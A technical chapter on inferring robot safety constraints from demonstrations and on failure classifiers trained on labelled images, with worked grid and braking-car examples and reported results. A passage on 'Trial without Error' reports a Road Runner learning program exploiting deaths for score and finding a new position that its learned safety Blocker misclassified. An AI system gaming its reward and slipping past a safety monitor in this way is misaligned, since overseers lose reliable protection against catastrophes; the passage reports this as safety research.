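Those two percentages suggest where to stop. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's method as a greedy search that starts with nothing forbidden and repeatedly adds whatever raises the likelihood most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that subtracts a penalty for the size of the forbidden set. With a penalty of 0.1 per cell, the search adds the centre, which gains 0.85, and stops before the bottom-middle cell, which would gain 0.075. With a penalty of 0.05,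 it forbids both. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so whether the bottom row is open depends on the penalty the engineer chooses.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

A grid of cells becomes unmanageable when the state has many variables. A formulation that scales better comes from Kim and colleagues (2023), whose method Qadri and colleagues set out as a game between two players, both of them optimisation programs. The policy player looks for the behaviour with the highest reward that obeys the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a cost function c that is high where the policy goes and low where the expert goes:

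ĉ = the c that maximises the average over tasks of [ J(policy, c) − J(expert, c) ]

J(policy, c) is the policy's total cost under c, and the average also includes policies from earlier rounds. In practice, the constraint player can be a neural network trained to distinguish the policy's states from the expert's. The policy player then starts the next round with the new constraint.

On the grid, the policy player starts without a constraint and goes straight through the centre. The expert never does, so the constraint player puts a high cost there. In the next round, the top and bottom routes are equally good, and the policy player may take each half the time. If it does, it sometimes visits the bottom row, which the expert never does, so the constraint player forbids that row too. With only one task, the game adds the same unsupported constraint as the likelihood method.

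A second task can correct this. Suppose the expert also walks from bottom-left to bottom-right along the bottom row. If the constraint player keeps a high cost on the bottom-middle cell, the policy player has to take a longer route. Only the expert then incurs the cost, which lowers the constraint player's score, so the constraint player removes the cost over further rounds. A second task can also confirm a hazard. If the expert went by way of the top row instead, she would be passing up a two-move route whose only unvisited cell is the bottom-middle one.

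### When the demonstrator has other reasons

All three methods need the reward in advance. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Suppose the woman on the grid enjoys the light from a window along the top row, and values each of its three cells at more than two-thirds of a move. The top row is then her best route even if nothing is forbidden. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry deal with this by first learning a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space. They then attribute changes in later walks to a new obstacle. This works where someone can observe the same people without the hazard, which would be difficult for the off-road driver.

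A demonstrator may also take a detour out of habit. If the woman always goes along the top row even though the centre is clear, the integer program still returns the centre as guaranteed unsafe, because the guarantee assumes that she was looking for the shortest route. Repeating the demonstration strengthens the wrong conclusion, because the model treats each crossing as an independent choice. After ten identical crossings, the likelihood favours a forbidden centre over no constraint by about 180 million to one, and it favours closing the bottom row as well by a further 1,024 to one.

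Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by letting the engineer specify how far from optimal a demonstration may be. If the four-move demonstration may be up to 50% longer than the shortest safe route, that route must take at least 4/1.5, or about 2.7, moves. The two-move route through the centre is shorter than that, so the centre still counts as forbidden. If the allowance is 100%, the threshold falls to two moves and the software infers no constraint from the demonstration. This avoids mistaking the demonstrator's habit for a constraint, but it would also miss a real obstacle.

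Another experiment used a graded version of the method, with people steering a car in a driving simulator. It treated any route with a cost below 90% of the demonstrated route's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a route was unsafe fell steadily to zero. The recovered obstacle had the largest error of all the experiments, as expected, because some of the labels were bound to be wrong.

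Giving the woman a different task can expose some habits. If she goes along the top only because she usually takes that route to her desk, she may walk straight through the centre when asked to go from top-middle to bottom-middle. One such walk is enough to correct the inference, because Chou and colleagues discard any inferred unsafe route that conflicts with a demonstration. But if she always keeps to the walls, she will behave on every task as if the centre were blocked, and no additional task on this grid will reveal the difference.

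A demonstrator's habit usually produces a false-unsafe error, which slows the robot or blocks its task. A careless demonstrator can cause a false-safe error. If the centre is slippery and she crosses it once without falling, the software records it as safe. Scobee and Sastry note that their method learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one lucky crossing can prevent it from learning to avoid the centre, even if she went around many other times.

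The assumption that all demonstrations share a constraint can fail similarly. If the floor is wet on Monday and dry on Tuesday, software that combines the two days' recordings will treat the centre as safe on both days. Even a constraint that all the demonstrations share may have nothing to do with safety. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine cannot. Software that starts from a generic model of a car could infer both limits, but it could not determine from the recordings whether exceeding either one would be dangerous.

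### Results with neural networks

Recent experiments have represented the constraint with neural networks and tested it by how the controllers that depend on it behave. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, trained a complete safety filter this way. Their method uses a reference controller, which heads for the goal and ignores safety, instead of a reward. One network learns to score the states that the simulated controller visits as 1 and those that the expert visits as −1. The method then applies a chosen threshold to this score to label states from new simulations as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns a control barrier function from these labels.

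They tried it on four simulated machines, and compared it with the same kind of barrier function trained on the true labels. The figures are percentages of runs:

| Machine | Collisions, inferred labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
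| Car with limited turning | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai describe the two as comparable. That is fair for the pendulum and roughly fair for the car and the point robot, but the quadrotor hit the ground about eleven times as often with inferred labels. Part of that gap came from searching a coarse grid of actions to speed up training. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3%. With two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor collided in 66% and 75% of runs.

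These tests suited the method's premises because the expert in each task was a safety filter wrapped around the same reference controller that the method received, so it left the expected route only to avoid failure. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if an expert detours for any other reason, their method will mark the states the expert bypassed as unsafe. The results also depended heavily on the threshold, which they set at 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. To tune it by counting collisions, an engineer would already need the definition of failure that the method is supposed to provide.

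Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, drop the assumption that the machine's dynamics are known in advance. Their method first learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's recordings. It then takes 24-step stretches of these recordings, changes the actions at random in 64 ways, and uses the model to predict where each variation would lead. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert did, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps. A neural network then learns to score these variations as constraint violations.

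Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an ideal case, any variation that scores better than the expert's demonstration must break a constraint. Otherwise, the expert could have done better by following that variation and would not have been optimal. The proof requires a perfectly optimal expert and exact predictions, and they don't expect either in practice. They therefore checked the retained variations against the true constraints, which the learning software never received. In five simulated walking and running tasks, between 92% and 100% of the variations contained a violation. This supports the inference for experts that closely pursue a known reward, but it doesn't show how often the inference would hold for people.

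The second part of their method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. They imply that if the expert could still gain reward by moving slightly in some direction, a constraint must be blocking the move. A demonstration that runs along a constraint's boundary can therefore show where part of that boundary lies.

In four simulated mazes, the region that the network marked as unsafe overlapped the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425, even though it also received recordings that could contain violations. For the walking and running tasks, Zhang and colleagues used each learned constraint to remove apparently unsafe examples from a controller's training data. They then counted violations in test runs of 1,000 steps:

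| Task | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker, speed-limited | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged walker, joint-limited | joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner | backward position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell by between 35% and 97%, but the two-legged walker still broke its speed limit in about 7% of steps. In a further test, a neural network's estimate replaced the known reward, and violations rose in all five tasks, from 15.3 to 89.4 for the joint-limited walker. Training the network to also match the slope of the true reward reduced violations again, but this requires knowing the true reward.

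Zhang and colleagues also tested each half of the method alone. With only the better-scoring variations, the network rejected every example in a separate set of recordings, including the safe ones, while with only the boundary conditions it usually accepted too many. For the speed-limited walker, 77% of the examples were truly permissible, and the network accepted 99% with the boundary conditions alone and 68% with both. The variations helped the network rank dangerous states above safe ones, and the expert's recordings helped set the threshold between them.

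### Comparing intended and filtered actions

Many of these difficulties arise because the software has to guess what the demonstrator would have done without the hazard. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guess when the demonstrator is a robot with its own safety filter. In the paper's example, two robots carry furniture together, and only the first knows about an obstacle. They share a goal and a planner, so the second robot can calculate which action the first would have taken without its filter. It then infers where the obstacle is from the difference between that action and the one the first robot actually took.

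For a round obstacle, the second robot can calculate the position exactly. Suppose the first robot is 3 m from the centre of an obstacle of radius 1 m, and plans to move 1.5 m straight towards it. The barrier function is h = (distance to the centre)² − 1, which is 8 here. If the filter lets h fall to no less than three-eighths of its value in one step, h must stay at 3 or more. The robot must then stop 2 m from the centre, so the filter shortens the move to 1 m. The second robot sees a move of 1 m where it expected 1.5 m. The change in the action points directly away from the obstacle, which gives the direction. If t is the distance from the first robot's new position to the centre, the filter's rule gives

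t² − 1 = ⅜ [(t + 1)² − 1]

The solutions are t = 2 and t = −0.8, and only the positive one is possible, so the centre lies 2 m ahead.

The calculation requires knowing the obstacle's shape and radius and the filter's settings, and the obstacle must be the reason for the change. A filter may also alter an action to keep the robots at the right distance from each other, so Nguyen and colleagues first check whether that alone explains the difference. They prove that the obstacle's position is uniquely determined for obstacles of this kind, provided that the filter is intervening. From 10 m away, for example, the same filter would permit a move of up to 3.8 m, so it would leave the planned 1.5 m move unchanged and the second robot would learn nothing about the obstacle.

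### Hazards that no demonstration came near

On the 3×3 grid, suppose the bottom-middle cell is an open stairwell. The woman's walk along the top row would be the same with or without it, so the integer program leaves the cell undetermined. Maximizing likelihood without a penalty forbids one of the three bottom cells, any of which would explain her walk equally well. Adding a penalty large enough to prevent unsupported constraints leaves the stairwell cell allowed. If the stairwell were instead in a fourth row below, it would not lie on any route of four moves or fewer, so forbidding it would not change the likelihood.

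Software that treats unvisited states as safe will therefore make false-safe errors wherever a hazard lies away from the demonstrated tasks. Treating those states as forbidden instead marks some safe states as unsafe. Yang and Sibai saw this with the point robot, where the expert passed close to a round obstacle in the middle of an open area. The learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle, but it also covered empty space far away because the expert had never gone there. If a robot starts in such a region, its filter may permit no useful movement. Demonstrations alone cannot show whether a given unvisited state is safe.

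More varied tasks help, but someone has to know where to send the demonstrator, and a task that brings her near an unknown hazard may be dangerous for her. Another remedy is to learn a constraint on a property that many places share. Chou and colleagues simulated a robot that slips on steep ground and inferred a limit on slope instead of a map of forbidden places. Their software recovered the exact limit, a slope of 0.05, from a single safe path through hilly terrain. Such a limit also applies to hills the demonstrator never visited, as long as steepness is what makes them dangerous. But the engineer has to supply slope as the relevant property, and a slope limit would not keep the robot off thin ice on level ground.

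## Which set the demonstrations identify

A driver who never hits a wall also never drives toward one too fast to stop. Her recordings therefore contain no states from the failure set or the rest of the unsafe set. Qadri and colleagues concluded that inverse constraint learning recovers the unsafe set from such recordings, not the failure set. This matters when using the learned set as F̂, because the unsafe set, unlike the failure set, depends on the demonstrator's brakes.

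### Two constraints with the same best behaviour

Qadri and colleagues start with a lemma about two experts who have the same machine and the same task. One must never enter the failure set F, and the other must never enter the unsafe set, here written U. According to the lemma, the same policies are optimal for both.

The first expert, who must avoid F, must also avoid U, because once she entered U nothing she did could keep her out of F. The second expert, who must avoid U, also avoids F, because F lies inside U. Both experts therefore choose from the same permitted policies, so their best policies are the same too. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s², forbidding d < 0 allows the same drives as forbidding d < v²/16, so no number of safe recordings from that car is enough to tell which rule the driver had in mind.

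The argument holds only if failure is unavoidable from every state in U and happens before the recording ends. Suppose a race and its recording end 10 m before the wall. A driver can cross the line at 20 m/s, and her recording will then contain a state from which she can't avoid the wall, but no crash.

Disturbances cause a similar problem. For the car whose brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s², the worst-case boundary at 20 m/s is about 33 m. When the brakes deliver the full 8 m/s², a driver can start braking at 28 m and still stop in time, so her recording passes through a state that is unsafe under the worst-case computation. The lemma covers only experts who would stay safe under the worst disturbance.

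### What an ideal classifier recovers

The lemma implies that safe demonstrations are consistent with either set. Qadri and colleagues then prove a theorem about which set the software picks in an idealised version of the first round of the game between a policy player and a constraint player.

Both the policy player and the expert earn a bonus for *entropy* (randomness in their actions) on top of the task reward, so each occasionally tries every action its constraints permit. The policy player has no constraint yet, so it visits every state with some probability, including states inside the obstacle. By the lemma, the expert never enters U, but it visits every state outside it.

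The constraint player is a classifier that can give any score to any state. It learns to score the policy player's states above the expert's, and its best possible score for a state s is

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where each ρ is the share of time spent in that state. If the policy player spends 0.2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 0.1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert spends only 0.001% of her time there, the score is about 5.3. If she never goes there, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Since the expert visits every state outside U and none inside it, the states with infinite scores are exactly the unsafe set.

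### Safe states that the expert never visits

The premise that the expert visits every safe state is the hardest to satisfy. On the 3×3 grid, an expert with an entropy bonus would sometimes take the bottom row, so those cells would have finite scores. If the expert were the woman who always walked along the top, their scores would be infinite.

Randomness doesn't always help. If a courtyard is enclosed by walls, the unconstrained policy player can drive through them, but an expert who starts outside can never get in, so the classifier marks the whole courtyard as unsafe. Excess caution also causes safe states to be marked as unsafe. If a driver travelling at 20 m/s always starts braking 40 m from the wall, although 25 m would be enough, the learned boundary at that speed will be 40 m. Without full coverage, even an ideal classifier recovers the unsafe set plus any safe states that the expert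 avoided for other reasons.

An earlier experiment came close to testing the theorem's one-round construction. As a baseline, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trained a classifier once to separate an unconstrained agent's runs from an expert's. Agents trained with this classifier performed much worse than those trained with the paper's own method, which repeats the comparison over many rounds and penalises unnecessary constraints. When the researchers transferred the classifier's constraint to two other simulated robots, neither violated the true constraint, but both earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. The paper attributes this to the classifier forbidding too much.

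Qadri and colleagues reply that several tasks together cover more of the safe states than one task does. For example, a task that starts inside the courtyard would show that the courtyard is safe. The theorem still holds as long as the tasks share the same states, dynamics and constraint, because the classifier can use the expert's visits summed over all the tasks, and the expert never visits states in U in any of them.

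This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the visits from all tasks combined must still cover every safe state, and a driver who brakes early on one task will probably brake early on the others. Kim and colleagues, who developed the multi-task algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), acknowledge that their analysis does not account for errors from having a limited number of demonstrations. More tasks also take more computing, because the policy player has to learn each one by trial and error.

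### An agile car and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. It had to drive between various points without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. They built two versions that differed only in how strongly the controller could act:

| | Agile car | Sluggish car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range (negative is reverse) | −0.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
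| Fastest turn, in radians per unit of time | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Largest outside push along each axis | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The unsafe sets differ because the cars can reverse at different speeds. If the agile car is facing the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it forward at 0.6, it can reverse at 0.9 and get away. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is too close to turn aside, the disturbance will push it into the obstacle.

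For each car, a reinforcement learning program given the obstacle's location generated about 200 expert demonstrations with different starts and goals. The multi-task algorithm then learned a constraint from the demonstrations alone. Its neural network gave each state a score between −1 and 1, and Qadri and colleagues counted states with scores above 0.6 as unsafe. For comparison, they computed each car's true unsafe set with a standard reachability solver on a 200×200×200 grid.

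The learned sets resembled the true unsafe sets, and the sluggish car's set was larger, as the theory predicts. The obstacle was identical in both cases, so a method that recovered the failure set would have returned the same disc each time. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the 200 tasks covered poorly.

They also report accuracy, precision and recall over three training runs. In the text they present these scores as evidence of a match with the unsafe set, but in the caption the reference is the failure set, so the comparison of shapes is the clearer evidence. That comparison comes from one simple machine with one obstacle, and the experts were programs, which don't have the habits of human drivers.

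According to Qadri and colleagues, earlier researchers missed the difference because they usually tested agile systems. A machine that can stop or turn almost instantly cannot avoid a collision only when it is almost touching the obstacle, so its unsafe set and failure set nearly coincide. In the 3×3 grid, an extreme case, a person walking one cell at a time can always stop before the next cell, so the two sets are identical and the example cannot show which one the software has learned.

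### Moving a learned boundary to another car

Learning the unsafe set can be an advantage if the filter will run on the machine that gave the demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues point out that it provides an estimate of the unsafe set without anyone having to specify F, and can speed up the search for a safe policy by ruling out doomed states early. A filter would still need a fallback policy, because a boundary alone doesn't determine which action leads away from it.

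Problems can arise when the filter runs on a different machine. Two braking cars illustrate this, though the example isn't in the paper. One brakes at 8 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², like the earlier car on a dry and a wet road, so from 20 m/s they need 25 m and 50 m to stop. Suppose the software has learned both unsafe sets perfectly, as d < v²/16 and d < v²/8.

If an engineer installs the first car's learned set directly as the override boundary on the second, the filter brakes too late, as it did on the wet road. Even with full braking from 25 m, the car hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s.

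If she instead treats the learned set as a failure set and runs the reachability computation with the second car's brakes, she gets the correct boundary, 50 m. To check this, suppose the car brakes from there. By the time it slows to 10 m/s, it has covered 37.5 m and has 12.5 m left, while the learned boundary at that speed is only 6.25 m. It stops just as it reaches the wall, without having crossed the learned boundary.

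In the other direction, the learned set holds the better car to 50 m when 25 m would do. Recomputing doesn't help, because a reachability computation can add states to a set but never remove them. At 20 m/s, the boundaries are:

| Demonstrations from | Filter runs on | Learned set used directly | Learned set recomputed | Correct boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² car | 4 m/s² car | 25 m (hits wall at 14 m/s) | 50 m | 50 m |
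| 4 m/s² car | 8 m/s² car | 50 m | 50 m | 25 m |

An engineer who doesn't know which set she has learned should therefore recompute the unsafe set for the new machine. As long as the learned set contains the whole failure set, the result will contain the machine's whole unsafe set, and the only drawback will be some unnecessary caution.

Recomputing avoids counting the stopping distance twice only because the learned boundary shrinks to zero as the car slows down. If all the recordings were made at 20 m/s and the software learned a fixed limit of 25 m, the second car would have to stop 25 m short of the wall, and the recomputed boundary would be 75 m.

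Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer for a policy that optimises its reward while obeying the learned constraint. Such a policy has to plan ahead to avoid the forbidden states, so their analysis corresponds to the recomputed column, and the crash doesn't appear in it. They agree that moving a constraint from a sluggish machine to a more agile one makes the second machine too cautious. They also assume that some policy can satisfy the transferred constraint, but this assumption may be false. For example, if a task required the better car to pass a point 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s before braking, the constraint learned from the weaker car would rule out the task, even though the manoeuvre is safe.

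They also conclude that moving a constraint from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one makes the sluggish one too cautious. The two-car example contradicts this, and so does the paper's assumption that the agile machine's unsafe set lies inside the sluggish machine's. U₈ is the unsafe set of the car with stronger brakes, and U₄ is that of the car with weaker brakes. Recomputing from F with the weaker brakes gives U₄. Recomputing from U₄ gives U₄ again, because the weaker car can always stay outside U₄ if it starts outside. Since U₈ contains F and lies inside U₄, recomputing from U₈ must also give U₄, so the weaker car avoids exactly the states it should.

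The form of the constraint also affects whether it transfers to a new setting. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares hard constraints with penalties subtracted from the reward. In a version of the paper's example, a route through a hazard earns a reward of 2 and a safe route earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 on the hazard reduces the first reward to 0.5, which explains why the expert takes the safe route. If the routes earn 2.5 and 0.5 in a new setting, the hazardous route is worth 1 after the penalty, so the robot takes it. A hard constraint would still rule out that route, however high its reward.

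Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the robot out of states that violate the constraint in both the old and new settings. When a constraint is moved from the better car to the weaker one, those states extend only to 25 m, so the guarantee doesn't cover the states between 25 and 50 m. Their experiments used four grid worlds in which the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Hard constraints remained safe and penalties did not, but an agent on a grid has no momentum, so these tests don't show whether hard constraints would remain safe in the braking problem.

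### Recovering the failure set itself

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Every machine's unsafe set contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and it may be much smaller than any single machine's set. They propose this as future work and don't test it.

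For the two cars, the intersection of d < v²/16 and d < v²/8 is d < v²/16, the unsafe set of the car with stronger brakes. Adding more cars with weaker brakes doesn't change the intersection. To bring the boundary within 1 m of the wall at 20 m/s, one of the cars would have to brake at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. When machines differ only in agility, an engineer might as well collect all her demonstrations from the most agile one.

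The intersection is more useful when machines have different strengths. One vehicle might swerve well but brake badly, while another brakes well but can hardly steer. A state in front of a tree is in the intersection only if the first vehicle can't swerve in time and the second can't stop in time.

With imperfect classifiers, however, a single mistake can remove a real failure from the intersection. If three learned constraints each have a 5% chance of missing a particular failure state, and their errors are independent, the intersection has about a 14% chance of missing it.

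Another option, which Qadri and colleagues also leave for future research, is to learn the constraint over features that don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose the classifier for the braking car receives only the distance d, without the speed, and in some demonstrations the driver parks by creeping to within a few centimetres of the wall. The classifier can't distinguish 10 cm at walking pace from 10 cm at 20 m/s, so it marks that distance as safe. Distances below zero are the only ones that never appear in the demonstrations, so the learned set is d < 0, which is the failure set itself. Either car can then compute its own stopping distance from that set. If the demonstrations included no parking, the method would place the boundary at the closest distance recorded.

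*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a successful transfer of this kind. The researchers trained a constraint on only the position of a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. They chose position because the robot had few other state variables in common with the simple point robot to which they then applied the constraint. The point robot had a different task and performed as well as an expert that knew the true constraint. If both robots could stop close to the line, their unsafe sets were nearly the same as the failure set, so the transfer would have been easy in any case.

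An engineer can also narrow the possibilities by specifying the form of the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues study robots with momentum, but they know the obstacle's shape and size in advance, so their method recovers the obstacle itself and can't return a set that also depends on speed. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of their method that fits the unknown parameters of a constraint whose form is known, though errors in the learned dynamics can shift the result.

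As with the slope limit, the engineer has to choose the features or the form by hand, and a bad choice can hide a failure. Suppose a robot may touch a box gently but must not strike it. The demonstrations will include gentle contact, so a classifier that receives only position will mark contact as safe at every speed. Leaving speed out of the features causes this false-safe error.

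## Failure classifiers trained on labelled images

Labelled images can include the failures that safe demonstrations leave out. An engineer collects images of the robot at work, including some of failures, and someone labels each image "safe" or "failure". A neural network, called a *failure classifier*, then learns to predict the label from the image. F̂ is the set of states that it classifies as failures. The method suits failures that have no usable formula, such as the spilled sweets.

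### Turning labels into a margin

A filter needs a margin function, so the classifier has to output a number that is negative for failures and positive for safe states. Nakamura and colleagues train theirs by minimising a *hinge loss*:

L = (1/N_safe) Σ over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + (1/N_fail) Σ over failure frames of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Here z is the latent state, a vector of numbers that a learned model computes from the robot's observations, and ℓ(z) is the classifier's output. N_safe and N_fail are the numbers of frames with each label, and δ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. With δ = 1, individual frames contribute as follows before averaging:

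| Label | Output ℓ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.4 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Safe | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Failure | −1.1 | 0 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If δ were zero, the network could output 0 for every picture and have no loss. F̂ would then be empty, because no output would be negative. With δ = 1, the same output gives a loss of 1 on the safe frames and 1 on the failures, so the network can only reduce its loss by separating the two. The exact value of δ matters less, because if δ is doubled, the network can double its outputs and leave every sign unchanged.

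The classifier's score doesn't measure distance to failure, because training stops pushing a frame's score further once it has passed δ. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean half a metre from failure, though the score still gives some information about near misses. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a cruder conversion, which gives every failure the same negative number and every other state the same positive number. The signs are correct, but the margin no longer shows whether the robot is getting closer to failure.

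Averaging safe frames and failures separately keeps the more common label from dominating the training. In a dataset of 9,000 safe frames and 1,000 failures, each failure then counts nine times as much as each safe frame.

### Who labels, and what counts as failure

In two of their three experiments, Nakamura and colleagues had software label the frames. For the simulated vehicle, the software checked the vehicle's true position against the disc. In the second experiment, a simulated arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. The software recorded a failure when either red block leaned more than about 33° from upright (within 1 radian of lying flat). The classifier received camera images and readings from the robot's joints, but not the block angles used to label the frames. Both experiments therefore test whether a classifier can learn a rule that someone has already written.

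Only the third experiment, which used a real bag of sweets, needed people to label frames by hand for visible failures. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator picked up the bag without spilling, and in the other 150 the operator spilled some sweets. Someone has to cause a failure before a camera can record it, which does little harm when sweets spill but is unacceptable when the failure would injure someone.

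The labelling rule can matter as much as the images. Nakamura and colleagues count only a fallen block as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues count any disturbance of a named object from its initial state as a failure, even if the robot only nudges it with another object. If the arm pushes a block 2 cm sideways and the block stays upright, the image is labelled safe under the first rule and a failure under the second. A classifier can learn either rule, and testing can't show that the engineer chose the wrong one because the test labels follow the same rule.

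Annotators also have to decide when a failure begins. In one recorded run, the arm hit the red blocks hard enough to knock them over. The classifier marked only the last frame, frame 28, as a failure, because the blocks were not down until then. The safety value function, computed from the classifier, was already negative at frame 14, when the blocks began to tip. An annotator who marked frame 14 as a failure would be labelling the unsafe set by eye. Those labels would depend on how well that particular arm could recover, and a filter that used them as F̂ would account for the fall twice, once in the labels and again in the value function computed from them.

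### Accuracy and missed failures

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, 1,000 of which show a failure. A classifier that misses 100 of the failures and raises no false alarms is 99% accurate, even though it misses one failure in ten. A program that labels every frame "safe" would be 90% accurate.

The gap between the two figures is large for *vision-language models*, general-purpose models that answer questions about images. They could replace human annotators if they were reliable enough. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven of them pictures from simulated robot tasks, each with a written rule about which objects to avoid, and asked whether the picture showed a failure. Half of the 500 pictures did. These are five of the results:

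| Model | Overall accuracy | Failures caught | Safe frames recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Five of the eleven models caught fewer than one failure in ten. On the 10,000-frame test set, a model with the error rates of Gemini Robotics-ER would miss 436 of the 1,000 failures and raise 432 false alarms, but would still be 91% accurate. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models might help label training data but could not yet define a filter's failure set. They trained their own filters on distances from the simulator instead. Their broad definition of failure may have made the test harder, since a single picture doesn't always show whether an object has moved.

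Counting frames can also make a classifier seem more likely to catch a spill than it is. At 15 frames a second, a spill that stays in view for two seconds appears in 30 frames. If the classifier had an independent 10% chance of missing the spill in each frame, it would almost never miss it in all 30. But the frames show nearly the same sweets in the same light, so whatever hides the spill in the first frame will probably hide it in the rest.

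Suppose the 1,000 failure frames come from ten spills of 100 frames each. If the 100 misses are the first ten frames of every spill, the classifier detects all ten spills about two-thirds of a second late. If they are all the frames of one spill, it never detects that spill. Accuracy is 99% in both cases, so an engineer should count missed spills as well as missed frames, and remember that the test covers only ten spills. She should also hold out whole runs for testing, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and splitting a run would put near-copies of training frames in the test set.

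### Imitating a human who blocks dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to turn human judgements into a safety filter. The goal was for a program to learn Atari video games by trial and error without causing a single catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, the game received a safe action instead and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to predict, from the picture and the proposed action, whether the person would block it. The Blocker then replaced the person permanently.

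The researchers worried more about missed catastrophes than false alarms, so they set the Blocker's threshold very low at first, which made it block many harmless actions. They then raised the threshold until the program could learn the game.

Saunders et al. chose the catastrophes in "Trial without Error". In Pong, the catastrophe is moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it is shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it is losing a life on the first level. They call all three "locally avoidable", meaning that the right action at the last moment prevents them. The unsafe set is then barely larger than the failure set, so their classifier, the Blocker, needed almost no ability to predict later frames. Losing a point in Pong would have required more prediction, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

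Without oversight, the learning programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also stopped a program that had been trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A comparison program that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the evidence suggested that as this program continued to learn, it forgot what the penalties had taught it and had to relearn it by causing more catastrophes.

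Road Runner was harder. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn, so a program that maximises its score can gain by dying. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. This position looked different from the rest of the game, and the Blocker apparently misclassified it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

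Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or about one death every 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time a person takes per frame, ρ is the number of frames observed for each attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed for training. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Failures take longer to collect from a safer controller. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

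Later methods use human intervention differently. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes several of them. In HG-DAgger, a human driver takes control in unsafe situations, and the car's controller learns from the corrections. ThriftyDAgger lets the robot request help, within a set limit on the person's time, when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. HIL-SERL adds a person's corrections to a robot's trial-and-error learning, and reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second program to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over if that program fails.

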